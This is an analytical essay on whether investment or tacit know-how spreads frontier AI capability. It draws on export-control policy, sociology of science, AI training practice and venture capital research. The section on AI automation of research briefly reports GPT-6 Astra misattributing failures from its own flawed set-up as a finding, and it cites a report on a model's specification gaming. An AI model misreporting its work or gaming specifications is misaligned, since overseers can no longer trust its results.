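# Whether money or tacit know-how spreads frontier AI capability

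## What does it mean for money or know-how to spread frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the ability to build them. Diffusion is the spread of that capability to others from the companies and countries that had it first. The United States tries to slow its spread to China, partly by limiting investment. Its outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires notice of others. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a wider version. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), it would forbid American investment in Chinese AI systems regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. China's commerce ministry called the proposal discriminatory and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according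 to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). China also has its own restrictions. Kam (2026), in *The Chinese State Goes Abroad*, puts blocking offshore transfers of sensitive technology first among the aims of a new Chinese regulation on overseas investment.

The American policy is puzzling because leading Chinese AI companies can raise money at home. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, raised nearly $16 billion in a round that closed in the autumn of 2026, with Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions taking part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites registration records that list the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the telephone operator China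 Mobile among the investors, and the round valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion.

Even so, the Treasury's case for restricting investment rests partly on what comes with the money. In the current rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), it wrote that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". It listed the intangible benefits they can bring: standing and prominence, managerial help, access to investment and talent networks, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. Officials had listed much the same benefits in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), and added that they did not seek to cover passive investment, where the investor puts in money and takes no part in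 running the company. The policy therefore depends on the claim that a dollar from an active American investor does more for a Chinese AI company than a dollar from a Chinese source.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that are close to random. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of words. Further training then rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. After training, anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Its outputs are the answers, code and reasoning it produces. Training and running a model both use compute, which is the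 processing power of the chips.

A company that wants to build a frontier model needs chips, data, engineers, money and experience from earlier training runs. Experience is easy to overlook. Before the main run, a team runs many smaller experiments to choose the data mixture and model design, and to estimate how a method that works on a small model will behave on a large one. During the main run, chips fail and training can become unstable. Engineers who have been through this before can better judge which problems will pass and which require going back to an earlier saved state.

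The inputs are not freely interchangeable. A laboratory with plenty of money gains little from another billion dollars if no seller is willing or permitted to supply it with chips. Economists call the input whose shortage limits progress the binding constraint. This constraint can change over time, so a company may be short of cash in its first year and short of chips in its fifth.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

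Codified knowledge, such as a bread recipe, is written down, so anyone can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit know-how is skill that people acquire by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Most bakers, for example, learn how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough by handling it, preferably next to someone who already knows. In AI, codified knowledge includes papers, code, manuals and data sets. Judging from a few small experiments whether an idea justifies using the company's chips for a month is closer to tacit know-how.

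Tacit knowledge is different from secret knowledge. A laboratory's internal notes on its training methods are codified even if nobody outside ever sees them, and a thief or a departing employee could pass them on in an afternoon. Tacit skill spreads more slowly, even when its owner is happy to share it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a US Senate committee that foreign innovations are difficult to absorb without the tacit knowledge of the place where they arose (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023). He supports this with research on the international spread of technology in general and of renewable energy, so it is a reasonable starting assumption for AI laboratories but still needs evidence specific to them.

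Know-how also includes both engineering skill, such as training a large model, and skill in running a company. Kilcrease (2024), in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, focuses on the second and gives the example of a chip factory. Its operators need technical knowledge, which export controls can already cover, but they must also manage complex supply chains, keep a skilled workforce and find a commercial strategy that survives competition. Kilcrease wants investment controls to cover this management knowledge. The Treasury's list of intangible benefits has a similar emphasis. It doesn't include knowledge of how to train a model, and the nearest item is access to talent networks, through which a company may find people who have that knowledge. If investors do speed up frontier AI, much of the effect may come through recruitment and management, with little technical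 teaching by the investors themselves.

### Three things that may spread, and six routes

Ding uses "diffusion" for the adoption of a technology across a whole economy, by factories, shops and small firms. The dispute over investment concerns something narrower, the ability to build or run the most capable models. A country can do well at one and badly at the other. The narrower sense itself covers three separate achievements.

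The easiest way to acquire frontier AI capability is to run a copy of an existing model. A company that downloads or steals a model's weights and installs them on its own chips has the model's abilities at once, without knowing how the developer trained it. But the copy doesn't improve, so it falls behind as developers build better models.

Matching the frontier once is harder. The follower must train its own model to a level the leader reached earlier. The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it.

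A follower keeps pace if it matches each of the leader's advances without the lag growing. Suppose a leader reaches some level in January and a follower reaches it in September, eight months later. The leader advances again the following January. If the follower matches that advance by September of the same year, it is keeping pace. If it takes until September of the next year, the lag has grown to twenty months, and the first lag was a poor predictor of the second.

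Capability can travel from leader to follower by at least six routes, and they serve these achievements unequally.

| Route | What travels | What it helps a follower to do |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Money; from active investors also advice, contacts and reputation | Match the frontier and keep pace, by way of the chips and staff that money buys |
| People | Tacit know-how, and memory of unpublished methods | Match the frontier and keep pace |
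| Weights | A finished model | Run a copy, or start further training from it |
| Outputs | Examples of how the model answers and reasons | Match particular abilities, by training on the examples |
| Publications | Codified methods and results | Match the frontier, if the follower has the skill and chips to apply them |
| Chips | Compute | All three |

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, gives a follower a shortcut to abilities that the leader's model already has, but a follower that depends on it needs fresh outputs each time the leader moves ahead. A follower that relies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, similarly depends on somebody near the frontier continuing to publish them. The categories in the table overlap, however. A copy of a strong model can write code and help with experiments, so a company that can only run a copy today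 may use it to build a better model of its own later. A recruit can bring know-how that was current when they left their old employer, but it goes out of date unless the new team learns to produce more.

The claim that "capability spreads mainly through open weights" may be true if it means running copies of a model but false if it means keeping pace with the frontier. People often disagree over which route matters because they have different achievements in mind.

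### The counterfactual test

Money or know-how matters as a route for spreading frontier AI to the extent that closing that route would lengthen the capability lag. The amount that flows through a route is often a misleading measure of how much it matters.

A route's importance is how much longer the lag behind the frontier would be if that route closed and everybody had adjusted to the loss. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is eight months behind the frontier and gets 40 per cent of its money from American funds. If those funds withdrew and Chinese investors filled the gap within weeks, the lag would stay at about eight months, so the American money would have an importance near zero despite its size. Now suppose the same laboratory hired one engineer from a leading company, whose warning prevented a failed training run that would have set it back three months. The importance of that hire would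 be three months, even though it cost the laboratory only one salary.

Testing routes one at a time can mislead policymakers. A laboratory might be able to learn a method from either a published paper or a new recruit. Closing one source would cause no delay, because the laboratory could use the other, but closing both might add five months. Separate tests would correctly find no delay from closing either source, but would miss the effect of closing both. For inputs that need each other, such as chips and the engineers who can use them, adding up the separate effects would overstate the combined effect, because losing either one does most of the damage that losing both would do.

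Arguments of this kind already appear in the American debate, usually without the name. In May 2024 three specialists gave evidence to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Kilcrease argued that China has ample capital from domestic and foreign sources and that passive money is the easiest for other investors to replace, so controls should target "smart money", investment that brings expertise with it. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, reached the same view by noting that stock markets outside the United States were worth roughly $62.8 trillion. Because money is fungible (one dollar can replace another), Bauerle Danzman argued, keeping passive American funds out of China would be among the least effective ways to hold back its technology. Bauerle Danzman also judged the American investments of concern to be modest, but warned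 that even small deals can matter if they bring capital and expertise to a few key companies.

In contrast, Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, argued that it was self-defeating to block the sale of a technology to China while supplying capital that helps China develop the same thing. American holdings of Chinese and Hong Kong securities stood at $910 billion at the end of 2022, compared with $215 billion of recorded direct investment. On this view, money substitutes for missing know-how because it pays for the slow work of reinvention. Craig Singleton, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies quoted in Wiseman and Tang (2026), *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, similarly holds that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can.

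The $910 billion is weak evidence under the counterfactual test. It covers securities from all kinds of Chinese issuers, and an investor who buys existing shares pays their previous owner, so the company gains at most indirectly, through a higher share price that makes later fundraising cheaper. Scissors himself complained that no American agency published a breakdown by sector. But the case for ignoring passive money is also incomplete. Ample capital in a country does not guarantee funding for a particular young company with an unproven idea, and DeepSeek's success with investors in 2026 is little evidence of what an unknown start-up could have raised ten years earlier. Neither side at the hearing estimated the lag with and without American money, a comparison that would settle the matter.

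### Why money and know-how are hard to separate

That comparison is difficult partly because money and know-how usually arrive together. A venture capital fund, which buys shares in young private companies, often takes a board seat and gives advice under the same agreement that provides the cash. If the company then does well, neither its success nor a record of the deal is enough to show whether the money or the advice helped. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021 using Crunchbase, a commercial database of financing rounds. It concluded that tacit expertise passes from American funders to the companies they back. That is plausible, but its data cover investors, transactions and sums, and don't measure expertise.

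Money also buys know-how. It pays the salaries of people who already know how to train large models, and it buys the chips on which less experienced staff can learn by trial and error. Intangible benefits can also bring in money, as when a respected investor's name attracts other investors. The Treasury counts easier access to further finance as an intangible benefit, so at least part of what it distinguishes from money is money that arrives later.

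Money and know-how sometimes spread separately. An index fund that buys shares in a listed company supplies no advice, and an engineer who changes employer brings skill without investment. Regulation may create more such cases. Bauerle Danzman expected that investors banned from taking ordinary stakes might turn to business consulting, loans to start-ups or research collaborations between universities, and some of the expertise would then keep spreading after the equity investment had stopped.

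Even perfect data might not let us divide the credit cleanly between money and know-how, because the two can be worth more together than apart. Suppose extra money alone would shorten a company's lag by one month, better know-how alone would also shorten it by one month, and both together would shorten it by six, because skilled people with chips achieve far more than experts without chips or badly run machines. Four of the six months then come from the combination, and removing either the money or the know-how would add five months to the lag.

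## How much of the skill of building a frontier model is tacit?

If a follower can learn the same things from papers and code, keeping investors or recruits away from it doesn't deny it know-how. The importance of people in spreading know-how therefore depends on how much of the skill is tacit.

### Why written instructions can fail

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began with things that people know but cannot tell. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and some have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi thought that skilled people rely on many small movements while attending to the whole performance, and perform worse if they turn their attention to the movements. He thought intellectual skills had the same structure. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learned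 to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi granted that studies of movement can later identify some of what a cyclist does. Tacit knowledge can therefore become partly codified over time.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how the ability to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory built the laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Four of the twelve links he traced between laboratories involved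 a person moving from one to another for a long period. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and the builders had to go back with more questions.

The main problem was that the experts did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a circuit diagram that shows a wire joining a heavy capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Visitors to a working laboratory would see a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Somebody with only the diagram would put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working. The experts also sometimes thought a part had to be more precise than it did. One laboratory gave up on machining electrodes to the fine tolerances it believed necessary, while another filed them roughly to shape and a third used aluminium banister rail, both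 with complete success.

Some of the missing information was merely withheld. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer information the visitors hadn't asked for. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins later distinguished this concealment from harder cases, such as habits whose importance neither the expert nor the learner has noticed. He also described how difficult procedures become routine when science explains the skill involved, people learn it through contact with those who have it, or someone builds it into ready-to-use equipment.

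The 2001 study shows how quickly contact can end a long delay. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when struck or otherwise set vibrating, and no Western laboratory could match their measurements. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow physicist for a week, but neither visit produced the result. He came back in 1999, and they got it after another week of working together. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributed only part of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge, because Western scientists had also doubted the Russian results.

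MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that a skill that exists only in people can die with them. If nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, the physics textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft. Part of their evidence is that the Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American design in 1945 and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. They summarised this evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

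That comparison is weaker than it looks, because war had devastated Soviet industry and producing the materials took a massive effort. Britain also took longer than the United States, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project, so experienced people were evidently not enough on their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a state willing to take shortcuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly. Their cases are better evidence that a lack of tacit know-how delays a follower than that it can stop one.

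### Where the skill lies in a large training run

In AI, tacit knowledge would include choices that experienced staff make without thinking to write them down. Most public accounts of large training runs come from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

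A team first has to decide how much ordinary web text, code, mathematics and writing in other languages to train the model on, and which pages to discard as junk. Meta tested several mixtures on small models before choosing one for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the final shares: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. Meta did not publish the text itself, so a team that copies these shares may still train a worse model if it filters its data badly. Most of what that team lacks is secret rather than tacit, since Meta could supply it by handing over its files and filtering programs.

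The next step is to scale up from small experiments, using regularities that researchers call scaling laws. For a given amount of compute *C*, the best amount of training data *D* roughly follows

*D* = *A* × *C*^α

where *A* and α are numbers that the team estimates from small runs. Meta's final run used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. Over that distance, overestimating α by 0.05 would raise the recommended amount of data by about half, even if the curve were exactly right for the largest experiment. Anyone can use the formula. It is harder to judge which small experiments to trust, and whether an improvement that helps a small model will help a large one. Companies disclose little of the work behind these judgements. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but the figure left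 out all earlier research and trial runs.

Once the long training run begins, hardware fails often, and training can become unstable, with sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours, and most came from hardware faults. The fullest public record of how engineers respond to such problems is probably the logbook that Meta released with an earlier model, OPT, in 2022. Hardware failures forced its engineers to restart that run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Two years later, Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions to the Llama 3 run, and only three needed substantial human work. Software had largely taken over a job that required experienced staff in 2022.

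Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons at length before answering. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

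Suppose the model tries a question eight times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The designers therefore need questions that the model sometimes solves and a marking program that it cannot exploit. DeepSeek published the formula and described its marking rules for mathematics and code, but in January 2025 it published neither the questions nor the training code.

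### Attempts to reproduce reasoning models

DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone brought a freely available model with 32 billion weights to a score of 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. When Yu and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied the published method to a model of the same size and family, it scored only 30 per cent. *DAPO* traces the shortfall to several details. For example, the model's answers had become too alike, and the penalty for answers that ran out of space gave misleading training signals. The team also began to skip questions on which every answer earned the same reward, which raised the score from 42 to 50 per cent. This beat DeepSeek's figure with half as many training steps.

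The result fits both sides of the argument. As Collins would have predicted, the written method was not enough. Skilled outsiders who followed it fell 17 points short because of details that nobody had written down for them. But they worked out those details within about two months, apparently without help from DeepSeek, and could then write them down. They published their code and data so that the next team could start from a score of 50.

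Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open R1 project to rebuild the data and code missing from DeepSeek's release of R1. By May 2025 it had trained a model with 7 billion weights that roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. But it trained the model on reasoning written by the full R1, so it may have copied the product of DeepSeek's skill without acquiring the skill. The model was also far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion weights. This makes the project better evidence about recovering a method than about managing a frontier-scale run. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, so the published record probably makes reproduction look easier than it is.

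### Evidence that followers can relearn the skill

Followers have sometimes matched an advance when the leader had published almost nothing about it. In September 2023 Ding told the Senate committee that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". A year later OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and described the training only in general terms. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics, and within days another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported comparable results for its own model. Both companies already employed people who knew how to train large models, so these cases don't show that a beginner could have done the same.

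OpenAI had also given them the valuable information that the approach worked. A physicist made the same point to Collins about an older laser that takes great patience to start. Nobody who doubted that it could work would persist long enough, the physicist said, but "once you know it will go you can do it". Even the TEA laser had a case of near-simultaneous invention. Collins noted that a British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

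Software is also easier to copy than a laser. A program that trains a model contains every setting its author chose, including those the author never thought worth mentioning, whereas a laser's circuit diagram leaves out the length of the wire. A laboratory that publishes working code therefore shares much of the knowledge that would stay tacit in a written description of its method. The Allen Institute for AI went further with Olmo 3 (2025), releasing the training data and intermediate versions of the model along with the code. Companies also publish solutions to specific training problems. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot described a way to prevent one kind of instability and reported no sudden jumps in error while training on 15.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

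I think this evidence shows that much of the skill is secret or quickly relearned, but most of the evidence comes from work where trying again costs little.

 

A laboratory can replace judgement with trial and error if it can run hundreds of small experiments, but not if it has chips for only one or two very large runs a year. Suppose a company has 20 plausible ideas and one of them works. A newcomer who tests them in random order will need about ten tests on average to find it, while an expert who can rule out 15 in advance will need about three. That judgement saves more than two-thirds of the testing compute, which matters most to a company that is short of chips.

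### Can AI models supply the missing skill?

Experienced people would matter less if a follower could get the same judgement from an AI model. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a model. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after the testers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance.

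None of the models with access to the paper matched the original score, which is the more telling result for tacit knowledge. Newer models had probably read the paper in training, and the testers gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate experiment. Fable 5.1 began to build the published technique but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that the models were still limited both in having ideas and in carrying them out. The test covered only one technique, so the result may not generalise, but it resembles what happened to the laser builders who had only articles to work from.

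Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best two met 65 per cent of its requirements for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

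A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Choosing what to try next and noticing what matters in a result are close to the skills that a large training run requires.

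Models do much better when a program can score each attempt quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, that public tests already measure. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, and starting the automated researchers from human ideas did not improve their results. The people had at most eight hours each, so the comparison favours the automated researchers, which can keep trying. But if a company can rent many automated researchers, they would have the same advantage over its human staff.

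The models are also improving quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that, in a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible, Fable introduced new ideas, while the slightly older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings. Running more agents has not yet fixed the weakness in originality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which the agents, most of them studying language models, checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

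AI models can already replace some of the experience a follower needs to write training code, tune settings and check results. They are worse at replacing the person who decides which ideas should get the company's chips. Models will probably continue to replace more of this human expertise, and a follower with access to a good model can benefit.

Automation could also reduce the number of people who acquire the remaining skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which beginners learn tacit skills only by working beside experts. When machines take over entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, so some beginners work for weaker experts instead and learn less. Skill then spreads more slowly even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The model can also give the opposite result if automation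 lets the best experts run more projects and so take on more beginners. Ide did not study AI laboratories, but if the first effect dominates there, fewer people will learn the leaders' methods first-hand and be able to take them to a competitor.

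## What do investors give companies besides money?

A company that lacks experienced people may be able to find them through its investors. Venture capitalists say they do much the same things that appear on the Treasury's list of intangible benefits. It is harder to tell how much difference this work makes, because investors also choose which companies to back and may pick ones that would have done well anyway.

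### What venture capitalists report doing

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) is probably the fullest survey of the industry, covering 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. After investing, 87 per cent gave strategic guidance and 65 per cent gave operational guidance. Many also introduced companies to other investors (72 per cent) or customers (69 per cent). Fewer helped them hire board members (58 per cent) or employees (46 per cent). Operational guidance might include some technical advice, but none of the other kinds of help comes close to showing a company how to build its product.

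The investors spent about 18 hours of a 55-hour week working with companies they had already backed. In a separate survey, discussed below, the average investor looked after six or seven companies. Together, these figures suggest a little under three hours a week for each company. An investor could use that time to interview a candidate for finance director or argue over a budget, but could hardly teach a team how to train a large model, even if the investor knew how.

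Investors rate this help below their skill at choosing companies. The average firm considers 200 companies a year and invests in four. When Gompers and colleagues asked investors what contributes most to the value they create, 49 per cent said choosing companies and 27 per cent said the help they give afterwards. When asked why particular investments had succeeded or failed, the investors usually named the company's team and did not mention their own contribution.

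These answers are opinions, largely from well-connected American investors, because the mailing list drew on the alumni of three leading business schools, a fellowship programme and the industry's trade association. Investors have a reason to exaggerate how much they help companies, since they compete for the best founders. That makes it notable that they put selection first, although a reputation for picking winners also flatters them.

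### Selection and influence

Companies with good investors may do well because the investors picked better companies (selection) or because the investors made them better (influence). A simple comparison of funded and unfunded companies cannot separate the two.

Suppose 20 of 100 young companies have exceptional founders and succeed half the time, while the other 80 succeed one time in ten, whoever invests in them. Investors recognise 15 of the exceptional companies and back them, along with five ordinary ones. On average, eight of the 20 funded companies will succeed, or 40 per cent, compared with ten of the 80 unfunded ones, or 12.5 per cent. The funded companies succeed more than three times as often, even though their investors did nothing to improve their chances.

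Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing companies of the same age, industry and city. But investors also judge things that no database records, such as how a founder answers a difficult question, and they may fund companies that are about to grow anyway. Because funded companies receive advice as well as cash, even a study that assigned venture capital at random would measure only their combined effect.

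Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri's *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (2002) found that young Silicon Valley companies with venture capital were more likely than others to adopt stock option plans and formal personnel policies, and to hire a head of marketing. They were also quicker to replace a founder with an outside chief executive. Active investors would be expected to push for such changes, but they may also prefer founders who already intend to make them, so it is difficult to tell how much of the difference the investors caused.

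Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, tried to separate selection from influence by modelling how investors and companies pair up. The model comes from research on college admissions, where the best students and the best colleges also tend to end up together. It uses differences in competition between markets. A middling company may attract an experienced investor in a market where there are plenty of them, while an equally promising company has to settle for a novice in a market where they are scarce. If the first company then does better, the difference reflects the investor's influence. The method assumes that rival investors and companies affect who pairs with whom, but not how a given pair performs afterwards.

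The data covered 1,666 investments by 75 venture capitalists between 1982 and 1995. According to *How Smart is Smart Money?*, a summary of the research from Chicago Booth, the business school where Sørensen then worked, 15.1 per cent of companies would go public if an investor with no experience picked them at random. For an investor with 225 earlier investments, the figure was 38.9 per cent. Selection accounted for 13.8 points of the gap and influence for 10, or roughly 60 and 40 per cent. The published paper's abstract describes selection as almost twice as important as influence, which would put influence at a little over a third of the gap.

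This comparison between experienced and inexperienced investors is more useful for judging investment restrictions than a comparison with having no investor, because a company that loses an American backer will usually look for another. Sørensen's figures imply that replacing a veteran with a complete novice would lower a company's chance of going public by about ten percentage points, while replacing one veteran with another would change it little. Some of that difference may still come from money, because influence in the model includes anything an investor does for a company after they pair up, such as persuading other investors to join.

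### New airline routes as a natural experiment

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied what happened when a new airline route shortened the journey between an investor and a company it had already backed. The new routes varied how closely investors worked with their companies without changing which companies they had chosen. An airline's decision to fly to Salt Lake City has little to do with the prospects of one start-up there, so the new route is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing for some companies and not for others.

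The study covered 22,986 American companies from 1977 to 2006, about two-fifths of them in software or internet businesses. It focused on each company's lead investor, the one that had been with the company longest and was likely to be most involved in running it. About 40 per cent of the companies were more than 500 miles from their lead investor. New airline routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of company and investor by an average of 126 minutes, which can be enough to let an investor fly home the same day.

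One of the pairs was Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City, and its investor Flagship Ventures in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Until 1988 the fastest flight between the two cities stopped in Chicago. Delta then introduced a direct one. Simply counting Anesta's patents before and after 1988 would be misleading, because patenting might have been rising everywhere. The researchers dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among companies whose journey stayed the same:

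effect = (Anesta after − Anesta before) − (others after − others before)

If Anesta had gone from one patent a year to three while the others went from one to two, the estimated effect would be (3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1 patent a year. These numbers are invented, but the study used the same calculation across all its pairs. It assumes that, without the new flight, Anesta's patents would have changed by as much as the others' did.

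A boom in Salt Lake City could break that assumption by bringing both new flights and new patents. The full calculation therefore allows for each city's ups and downs:

*y* = *β* × *T* + pair + (company's city × year) + (investor's city × year) + controls + error

Here *y* is the outcome, such as patents, *T* is 1 once a faster route exists and 0 before, and *β* is the effect of the faster route. The pair term removes permanent differences between pairs, such as distance, and the controls are the company's age and stage of development. The two city terms absorb whatever happened in each city in each year. For example, Systemed, another Salt Lake City drug company, had an investor in New York, which had direct flights throughout. If Systemed's patents had also jumped in 1988, the cause would probably have been local.

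Bernstein and colleagues ran the same calculation for non-lead investors, who mostly supply money and leave supervision to others.

| Outcome | Faster route to the lead investor | Faster route to another investor |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 3.1% | Down 1.3% (not significant) |
| Citations per patent | Up 5.8% | Down 2.1% (not significant) |
| Chance of going public in a given year | Up 1.0 points | Up 0.8 points (not significant) |
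| Chance of a successful exit in a given year | Up 1.4 points | Up 1.4 points (not significant) |

A successful exit means the company went public or sold for more than $25 million. The effect looks small because it applies to a single year. If it lasted five years, it would add up to about seven percentage points. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 2.5 points a year.

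The patent effect, by contrast, is smaller than it sounds. The calculation uses the logarithm of one plus the number of patents so that it can include companies with none. Companies that gained a faster route averaged 0.28 patents a year. For a company at that average, the effect is about 0.04 extra patents a year, or one more patent every 25 years.

Several checks suggest that the flights caused the improvement. Patents and citations did not change significantly in the year before a route opened, and most of the effect appeared one to two years afterwards. The results held for routes that opened because airlines merged or set up new hubs, which no start-up could have arranged. When the researchers replaced each company's real investor with a random one in a major technology centre, a faster route to that investor brought no benefit. But when they controlled for local booms in particular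 industries, the effects on exits narrowly lost statistical significance.

The comparison with other investors is also less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. For patents and citations, only a faster route to the lead investor helped. For successful exits, the estimates for lead and other investors are almost identical, but the estimate for other investors is too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence that active investors matter more than passive ones therefore comes from the patent and citation results.

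The researchers also did not observe what investors did with the time they saved. In their survey of 306 venture capitalists, 83 per cent agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. Those visits may lead to better advice, but they may also make investors more willing to fund a company again because they know it better. New routes between two cities raised total venture investment between them by 4.6 per cent, and in a summary of an earlier draft, Bernstein and colleagues reported that both first-time and follow-up investments rose.

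### Which kinds of help are hard to replace

A natural experiment gives better evidence on this point. In *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, Ewens and Sosyura (2023) reconstructed the boards of more than 18,000 start-ups and identified those where an investor director died of natural causes or in an accident. They compared these companies with others backed by the same venture capital firm, so that differences in how firms choose companies would not distort the result.

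The death of an investor director raised a start-up's chance of failure over the next three years by 6.7 percentage points, from an average of 31 per cent. The chance of a successful exit fell by 9.6 points. Companies that did go public or find a buyer took 18 months longer to do so. The effects lasted even though somebody else took over the dead director's seat, so they measure both the disruption of the change and how much less the replacement could do.

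The clearest damage was to fundraising. Companies that had lost a director were 17 per cent less likely to raise another round, and those that succeeded took four months longer and attracted fewer new investors. Ewens and Sosyura found no significant effect on new products, staff growth or chief executive turnover. Patenting declined, but not consistently enough for a firm conclusion. Colleagues or a new director can probably take over most of the management help, but the original director's reputation and contacts among other investors seem much harder to replace.

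The four-month delay is the closest this research comes to measuring capability lag. A laboratory that waits four more months for its next funding round may order its chips four months later. If it already has the cash and is waiting for a supplier to deliver, the delay may not set it back. The benefit that is hardest to replace is therefore worth most to a young company that few investors have heard of, and least to one that investors are already competing to fund.

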